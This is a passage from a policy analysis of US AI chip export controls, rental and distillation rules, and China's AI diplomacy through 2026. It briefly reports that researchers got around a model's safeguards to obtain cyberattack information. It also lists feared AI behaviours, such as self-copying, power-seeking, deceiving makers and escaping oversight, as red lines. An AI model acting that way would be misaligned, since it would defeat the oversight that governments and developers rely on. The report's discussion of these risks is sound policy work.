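*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers' use of Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack led to the order. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The administration and the company were already in open conflict over military uses of Claude, which makes the motives harder to judge.

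Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the order on 26 June and withdrew it four days later. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had added safeguards that blocked more questions about hacking. It had also agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, DW reported.

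Fear of Chinese spies was reasonable, since UK AISI and CAISI later found that the best American models were far better at hacking than Kimi K3. But the order also cut off allied countries, and the new safeguards applied to every user. Concern about China was part of the legal grounds for the order, though Lutnick acted that week because of the Amazon finding.

The order also marked the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm added that the bureau had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that export controls did not cover remote use of cloud software. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick withdrew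 the order within three weeks, but the question of whether remote access is an export arose again in November.

### Megaspeed and rented chips

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of smuggling chips, also rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to it, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its sites, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

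The case became a scandal in November 2026 over Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Jensen Huang told members of Congress that he did not believe she was an intelligence asset. He resigned as chief executive and returned 11 days later with Trump's help. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

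On 15 November the bureau issued a rule on rented chips. WilmerHale noted in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the announcement described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Commerce Department does not usually describe its own rules this way, and the wording suggests that it had been reluctant.

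The rule requires a licence to supply a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review calculates that the limit is equivalent to about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 334 of its B200s, which are Blackwell chips. INF Tech's rental of about 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia would have been roughly seven times the limit. A separate licence requirement covers most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

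One gap in the rule is its exemption for data centres whose Chinese customers use the chips only to recommend products or content. Alibaba and ByteDance do this work and also build frontier models, so officials will have to distinguish between the two uses. The rule also does not cover chips rented inside the United States.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Officials had worried about rentals since 2023, and the House had passed a bill on them in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). In May 2026 the bureau had also clarified that sellers need licences to supply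 Chinese-owned companies outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The rule is 132 pages long, so work on it probably began well before Huang resigned.

On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said there would be a winner "in the race to control machine intelligence", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Scott wanted the door to China "slammed shut". In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang agreed that America must win, but thought it was best served when the world's AI ran on American technology. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

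### Rules and bills in December 2026

The rental rule took effect on 19 November, and the bureau is taking comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule also formally rescinded the diffusion rule. The H200 policy of January 2026 appears to remain in place, though it matters little while Nvidia is not shipping the chip.

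The rental rule may be open to challenge in court. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, and had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it the authority to control such rentals. The bill passed the House but has not become law. The bureau also now says that since 2023 its rules have covered data centres where a Chinese company is the main user. That is hard to reconcile with its statement in 2023 that it was still considering how to deal with rentals.

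Senators are considering other bills that would let Congress review chip licences for China, make the Commerce Department track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The chip industry's trade body, the SIA (2026), opposes one tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, because it would require untested mechanisms on the chips. Each bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January.

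Enforcement may matter more than any of these measures. The United States had eight export-control officers stationed abroad in 2025, only one of them in Southeast Asia. The total should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress funds the positions. In December 2025 one of these officers visited a warehouse to check a company's Nvidia servers and was shown dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, according to an indictment described by Mint. Some people in the industry expect the rental rule to increase smuggling, because small data centres with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to send their chips to China.

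### Responses to distillation

Chip rules do not stop a company from collecting the answers of a rival's model to train its own, a practice called distillation. After the White House's April 2026 memo, the State Department told its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations wanted to go further by imposing financial sanctions on the companies responsible and adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist.

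Blacklisting would add less than it seems to, because every company headquartered in China already needs a licence to buy the most advanced chips. Brandt hoped it would also discourage cloud providers and other suppliers from dealing with the listed companies. Financial sanctions would be a new penalty, and would particularly affect companies that want foreign investors.

If giving a foreigner access to a model is an export, as the legal theory behind the June order holds, the Commerce Department could also forbid American developers to serve accounts linked to Chinese developers. But American developers already try to block such accounts, and the main difficulty is finding them.

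### Where a claim about China changed a decision

We can be fairly confident that a claim influenced a decision if officials made the claim beforehand, the measure fits the claim, and nothing else explains the timing better. The October 2022 controls come closest to meeting these conditions.

| Decision | Claim about China | Role of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Controls of October 2022 | Advanced chips help China's military, and the US lead should be as large as possible | Moved the decision |
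| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Chinese companies get chips through other countries | Probably moved it, along with a wish to keep data centres in America |
| Repeal of the diffusion rule, May 2025 | None needed | Objections from industry and the treatment of friendly countries explain it |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | China should stay dependent on American chips | Accompanied a trade deal and lobbying by Nvidia |
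| H200 sales, December 2025 | Limited sales are compatible with a US lead | Shaped the conditions; no clear sign that it prompted the decision |
| Suspension of Mythos and Fable 5, June 2026 | Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use them | Helped supply the legal grounds; a reported bypass of safeguards prompted the order |
| Rental rule, November 2026 | Chinese companies rent chips they cannot buy | Determined the content; the Megaspeed scandal probably determined the timing |

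Most of the claims about China in US export policy are about what China could obtain from America, and few are about how good its models are. The stated reasons for the policy don't depend on whether the gap between American and Chinese models is three months or nine.

### DeepSeek as evidence for both sides

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the US chip export controls were a little over two years old. People who wanted to relax the controls and people who wanted to tighten them both thought DeepSeek's success supported their case.

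Huang called the export controls a failure in May 2025, saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Sacks warned against handing that market to Huawei. Their argument assumes that Chinese developers can build competitive models with the chips they have, and that buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's and so fund their improvement. It also assumes that the United States gains more from Chinese dependence on its hardware than from slowing Chinese AI development. DeepSeek's work to run V4 on Huawei's chips lends some support to the point about Huawei.

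Amodei came to the opposite conclusion within days of R1's release, in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought R1's low cost fitted a long-running trend of falling costs. He expected American companies to benefit from the same savings and spend them on bigger models, so the number of chips would still decide who led. He also pointed out that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia chips, some of which it could have bought before the government banned them.

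McGuire took V4's shortcomings, and its reported training on smuggled chips, as evidence that the export controls were working but had loopholes the government should close. Michael Horowitz, writing alongside him for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the focus on the capability gap was misplaced because cheap, good-enough models could win China more influence than the best model would.

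Neither Nvidia nor Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, is neutral. Both sides can also fit almost any result to their argument. Opponents of the controls can cite a strong Chinese model as evidence that the controls have failed, or a weak one as evidence that selling China more chips would do little harm. Supporters can attribute a strong model to leaks in the controls and a weak one to the controls themselves.

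Another model release would do less to settle the dispute than evidence on whether Chinese companies would buy less from Huawei if Nvidia could sell freely. The applications to ship 3.4 million chips suggest that they would like to. But Beijing reportedly told DeepSeek to optimise V4 for Huawei's hardware, and it has held up H200s in Hong Kong. That weakens the case for selling, because allowing exports cannot make China dependent on chips that its government won't let in.

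### Have the controls worked?

The American lead in AI has narrowed since the export controls began. Some experts put it at three years or more in late 2022, according to Chow, while most recent estimates are between four and nine months. This is the simplest evidence that the controls failed, though the early estimates varied widely and the rules took a long time to have an effect.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it reported training on H800s, chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. R1's success is therefore weak evidence about whether the 2023 rules worked, and almost no evidence about the December 2024 rules. Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory lasted into 2026 and delayed the effect of the December 2024 rules, so that effect did not show in Huawei's 2025 output.

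Chinese developers' complaints about chips, and DeepSeek's trouble serving V4, are some of the best evidence that the controls have had an effect. Several Chinese laboratories are lengthening their release cycles from six months to a year or more, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). But a shortage can push engineers to use chips more efficiently. V4 can handle very long documents with a fraction of the computing power that V3 needed.

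Huawei's growth is evidence for Nvidia's side. The company has said its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. But China wanted its own chips before 2022 and would have supported Huawei anyway. American restrictions on Nvidia's sales bring Huawei customers, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking tools limit what it can make for them.

The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips supply about 22% of China's AI compute, and rented chips slightly more. If tighter US controls stopped both completely, China would have a little over half its present compute. By the formula used earlier, in which a 13-fold advantage in compute equals a one-year lead, that would lengthen the American lead by roughly three months.

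The lead of years that McGuire predicts would take a much larger advantage, about 169-fold (13 × 13) for two years, compared with roughly sevenfold now. McGuire would also cut China off from American models and chipmaking tools, which could add to the lead over time. By the same formula, delivering all 879,000 approved chips would shorten the lead by only one or two months. The formula is crude, but it suggests that both sides exaggerate the effect of any single chip decision.

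Nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls, and the government has changed the rules too often, and enforced them too unevenly, to allow a clean comparison between periods with and without them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and American companies then began spending enormous sums on data centres. That spending would have increased the American lead in compute even if China had been free to buy every chip it could afford. Distillation, meanwhile, helped Chinese models catch up without more chips. A gap of seven months could therefore mean that the controls held China back, or that they made little difference and American companies spent more.

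## China at AI summits, the United Nations and scientists' meetings

Between 2023 and early 2026, governments held four general summits on AI and three on its military uses. Chinese officials attended all seven and signed the closing text at four, while the United States signed five. None of the texts is legally binding, and signatories agreed to do much more in some than in others.

| Meeting | China attended | China signed | US signed | What the signatories promised |
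|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | To study the risks of frontier AI together and support an international network of safety research |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | To develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities pose severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | To make AI inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | To cooperate on access to AI, skills and trust through voluntary programmes |
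| The Hague (military), February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | To keep discussing responsible military AI and share good practice |
| Seoul (military), September 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | To follow principles such as legal compliance, human accountability and appropriate human involvement |
| A Coruña (military), February 2026 | Yes | No | No | To apply international law and keep people responsible for military AI from design to use |

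### The four general summits

At Bletchley Park, China signed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether people misuse them or lose control of them. The promises were milder than this description of the danger. Each country would write its own policies, and the signatories recognised that these might differ.

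In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the European Union went further and agreed to work out when a model becomes too dangerous to release without safeguards, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Their examples were a model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China took part in the talks but did not sign, as The Independent also reported. China did not sign the previous day's leaders' declaration either, but that means less because only ten countries and the EU did, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

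The British government gave no reason for China's refusal and said it looked forward to working with China on the next summit. Beijing may have disliked the thresholds or joining a text drafted mainly by the United States and its allies. A Chinese company did sign the separate company commitments in Seoul, which also involved risk thresholds, so Beijing apparently tolerated the idea.

The United States refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, counted 58 countries among the signatories, including China, and cited analysts who thought the American refusal made China's proposals for AI governance more relevant. The Paris statement contained much less about severe risks than the Seoul one. China gave up little by signing it and looked more cooperative than the United States, so the signature is poor evidence of concern about safety.

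Both countries signed again in New Delhi. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries and two international organisations. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) had earlier counted 86 countries, and India's government later counted 91 endorsers in New India Samachar (2026). The declaration calls for secure and trustworthy AI but does not mention catastrophic harm, risk thresholds or loss of control. Its programmes are voluntary, and the signatories only "take note" of most of them.

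Seoul was the only one of the four summits where governments promised to define a level of danger, and the only one whose text China did not sign. That counts against the idea that China is eager for firm limits. But one refusal is weak evidence, and the United States has since moved away from such limits too.

### Military AI

The first summit on military AI, in The Hague, produced a call to action that almost any government could accept. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* describes it as "relatively unspecific", with the goals of more dialogue and more sharing of good practice. Fifty-seven states supported it, including China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) also announced a global commission to work out how armed forces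 could use AI responsibly.

The United States presented its own declaration in The Hague, with 12 more specific guidelines. China recommended working through the United Nations, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

China declined to sign the next text, the Blueprint for Action agreed in Seoul in September 2024. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) counts 61 supporters. Officials considered the blueprint more action-oriented than the first text, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. It said that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but this was probably not China's objection, since Xi agreed to much the same principle with President Biden two months later.

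At the A Coruña meeting in February 2026, the United States, like China, opted out of the joint declaration. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that 85 states attended but only 40 had endorsed the declaration three weeks later. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. Some delegates told Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign, so the low number does not only reflect their views on AI.

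Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, told the meeting that weapons must always remain under human control and that China would not join an AI arms race. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates a summary of Li's remarks and a blunter explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper. Jin wrote that China thought the principles were vague and would lock in the advantage of countries that already had the technology. Jin added that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy it.

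Jin does not speak for the government, but a party newspaper would be unlikely to print an explanation that Beijing found embarrassing. The explanation is also one we would expect from a country that thinks it is behind. Jin thought the United States had the opposite worry, that rules would erode its lead. Neither government could be sure the other would keep its word, because outsiders cannot easily inspect military software.

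China has not always backed its statements about human control with votes. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and RSIS reports that China, like every other nuclear-armed state, voted against it or abstained. The A Coruña text left out the global commission's proposal for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear launch decisions.

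### The United Nations

China prefers the United Nations because every country has one vote in the General Assembly, most members are developing countries, and American alliances count for less there than at a summit hosted by Britain or South Korea.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on the non-military uses of AI, both by consensus. The United States led the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Each country backed the other's text. The Chinese resolution also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which a reader in Washington could take as a complaint about export controls.

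In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, says the panel has 40 members with three-year terms and must publish an annual report on AI's opportunities and risks.

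When the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its AI panel in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it in voting no. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

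China's representative then asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". At the UN, capacity-building means training people and building infrastructure in poorer countries. The request is legitimate, but it would shift the panel of scientists partly away from studying dangerous models and towards studying who has access to AI.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel presented its first report, which it had finished in three months, and speakers called for adaptable rules, human rights protections and a narrower digital divide, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported no commitments from the session.

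Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. This position also serves China's commercial interests, because China sells and gives away AI models. Washington wants other governments to build on American technology, and Jia was telling them they don't have to.

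China made a more specific safety proposal later that month, in a paper for a UN meeting on cybersecurity. It called for a global standard for testing how much cyber risk large AI models pose, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). In the same week, the British and American institutes published their hacking tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3. A global standard would presumably give China a say in how such tests are done, which it lacks now. In the same paper, China complained about American restrictions by opposing technological monopolies and "exclusive arrangements".

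### China's own proposals

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its short list of principles says that AI should stay under human control, that governments should test systems according to their risk, and that developing countries should have a larger voice. It also opposes exclusive groups and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply of AI technology. The United States had tightened its chip rules the day before the announcement, but China must have drafted the text earlier, with the 2022 controls in mind.

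A 13-point action plan followed in July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. It added practical areas of work, including data, energy use, technical standards, open-source software and sharing information about threats. It also supported the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

At the same conference, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said at the time that WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

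Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the first members. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 countries had signed, about a fifth of the UN's members.

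WAICO is still more a plan than a working body. In November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described the organisation as preparing to become fully operational. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so one of the two dates may be wrong.

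No member of the G7 or the European Union joined at the founding. An opinion article, The Business Times' *Waico*, reports that Westerners tend to dismiss the organisation as a show, and argues that it can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. That seems plausible, because a ministry with few AI specialists will often adopt whatever guidelines, training courses and models come with help. Joining doesn't commit a country to siding with China. Indonesia had signed the Seoul statement on severe risks, and Pakistan has endorsed the A Coruña text that China refused.

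China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The article also says that people see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and AI technology. The United States had voted against the UN panel, so Xie could be fairly sure that it would decline.

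### Scientists' meetings and unofficial talks

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. Their best-known series of meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its leading figures include Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The first four meetings each ended with a joint statement.

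| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, Britain, October 2023 | Registration of models above a certain level of capability, and at least a third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers |
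| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements between countries on preparing for AI emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and independent research on how to verify compliance |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers before deployment, red lines that others can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design |

These texts are far more demanding than the summit declarations. They show that some of China's most respected computer scientists take the loss of human control over AI seriously and will say so in public. However, they are not government policy. For example, the participants at Ditchley Park wanted registration to cover copies of open-source models, while the closing statement of the 2026 Shanghai conference, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (EIN Presswire, 2026), calls open source a vital path to inclusive AI. Registering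 every copy of a Qwen or DeepSeek model would be very hard.

Chinese scientists also contribute to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned at Bletchley and that Bengio chairs. China nominated Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua, were senior advisers. China therefore stayed involved after declining to sign in Seoul, where the signatories pledged to support future editions. The report assesses risks and does not recommend policies, so taking part commits China to fairly little.

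The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, which is smaller and more private and includes former officials. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview with R. David Edelman, draws on seven years of such talks. Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, described AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons as concerns that the two countries share.

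Talks like these could influence governments in several ways. Participants can brief officials they used to work with. They can find out which ideas the other side would reject, which spares diplomats a public refusal. They can agree on what terms mean, which matters because Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. They can also draft language that officials later use.

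The evidence that this has happened is suggestive at best. The Beijing red lines covered weapons, deception and self-copying in March 2024, and the governments in Seoul named all three as severe risks in May. But Western researchers and companies had been writing about the same dangers for some time, and China did not sign in Seoul. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue discussed which targets should be off-limits to AI weapons years before Xi and Biden made their statement on nuclear weapons, but plenty of other people had raised the issue too.

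The careers of the Chinese participants are somewhat better evidence. Fu Ying, who led the Tsinghua side of the dialogue with Brookings, is a former vice foreign minister. Xue Lan, who signed the Beijing red lines, has chaired a government committee of experts on AI governance. People with such careers can reach the officials who write policy, though outsiders cannot see whether those officials listen. An official document crediting an unofficial meeting, or a participant's memoir, would be stronger evidence than any comparison of dates.

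### The network of safety institutes

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes, in San Francisco. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The members compare testing methods and have run the same tests on the same models to see whether they get the same results.

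China was not among them. At the time it had no single institute to represent it, and most of the members were American allies. Sharing tests with a rival is also harder, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information that could help someone make one.

Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Yao, Xue and Fu all had a part in it, which is the clearest case of people from the unofficial talks taking on a nearly official role.

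The association gives foreign institutes a point of contact. What it can commit to is less clear, because it has no regulatory power and at its launch had no testing staff comparable to UK AISI's. The word "development" in its name fits the usual Chinese position that governments should not pursue safety at the expense of growth.

China's absence from the network makes it harder to establish who is ahead. When CAISI, the American centre, reports that a Chinese model is eight months behind, no Chinese institute has checked the method, and sceptics can dismiss the result as politics. A joint test, in which each country's institute ran the same tasks on one open-weight model, would help show how far the results depend on the tester. CAISI's official task of evaluating "adversary" systems makes such a test more difficult to arrange.

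### What China may want

The day after the WAICO signing, Xi gave a speech in Shanghai that contained evidence for each of the usual explanations of Chinese AI diplomacy. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he called for more awareness of risk and for AI that stays under human control. He also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries and objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI.

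If China is motivated by real concern about risk, it should accept limits that put it at a disadvantage, including limits on its own models, even where nobody is watching. The Bletchley signature and the proposal for a global standard on cyber risk are consistent with such concern, but the refusal in Seoul and the vote on nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile with it. China's own rules and the conduct of its companies are better evidence than summit declarations, which are easy to make.

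If China were seeking influence over poorer countries, it would instead favour forums where those countries are in the majority, talk about access more than danger, and hand out training and technology. It would sign broad texts and avoid narrow ones written by rich countries. This matches most of what China did between 2023 and 2026, including its choice of Paris over Seoul and its request to the UN panel. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi told the Shanghai conference that WAICO answered the call of the Global South. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. American opposition to the UN panel made this sort of influence easier to gain.

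China might instead be using diplomacy mainly to escape export controls. That would explain why nearly every document, from the 2023 initiative to the July 2026 cyber paper, contains complaints about exclusive groups and coercion. But we would also expect Chinese negotiators to offer safety cooperation in return for chips. Nothing in the summit or UN record shows such an offer, though diplomats would be more likely to make one in private. Beijing's decision to hold up Nvidia's H200s in Hong Kong also counts against a simple version of this explanation, because a government desperate for American chips would have let them in. Beijing may care more about the restrictions on memory and chipmaking tools.

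These motives can coexist, and different parts of the Chinese state probably weigh them differently. A foreign ministry official looking for votes and a computer scientist worried about losing control of AI can support the same sentence about human oversight. It is more useful for another government to ask which promises China would keep if keeping them required sacrifices. If the concern about risk is strong, China should be willing to let outsiders test its best models before release, even if the chip rules stay as they are. If influence matters most, WAICO will spend its first years on training courses and Chinese software, and its guidelines will contain little about dangerous capabilities. If relief from export controls is the main aim, China's interest in safety talks should rise and fall with the prospect of getting it.

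## Talks between the US and Chinese governments

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials held only one round, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In Geneva, the American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. They announced no agreement and no date for another meeting. China wanted to discuss the chip controls, but the US treated them as a matter of national security and would not negotiate over them. In July China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and in November Americans elected a new president.

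The main result of the 2024 talks came in Lima on 16 November, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not.

The statement doesn't define its terms or provide a way to check compliance. It also leaves out uses of AI that armed forces are more likely to want, such as detecting incoming missiles or advising a leader how to respond. A president could keep formal control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and still order their use because of a machine's false alarm. Neither country supported the 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons.

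### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy. Each government gave its own account of the results on AI.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | A protocol on AI safety, according to Bessent on television; nothing on AI in the White House's written summary | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
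| New York, 20 September | A dialogue, and an American proposal for warnings about AI incidents | Talks on "AI-related issues" |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions, according to Trump and Bessent the next day | More communication on AI's safety risks, and AI that stays under human control |

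In May, China was keener than the United States to publicize the talks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit covered aircraft, beef and poultry but did not mention AI. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

By September, the US was giving more detail than China. After the New York meeting, Bessent told reporters that he had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal. The Chinese government may not have wanted to commit itself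 before the leaders met.

The US and Chinese accounts of the Washington summit are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used "AI" throughout. When reporters asked about the US term, the ministry did not adopt it, replying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference would matter only if officials argued that an incident involving an ordinary chatbot was not a "super intelligence" incident.

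The Chinese text mentions a separate plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither text defines an AI incident or names anyone to contact. A week after the summit, Bessent still described the notification process as something he planned to propose (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The leaders apparently agreed to have a channel and left its design for later.

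Bessent gave a fuller agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods would go well beyond the September texts, which provided only for an exchange of views and a line for emergencies.

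### What Shenzhen produced

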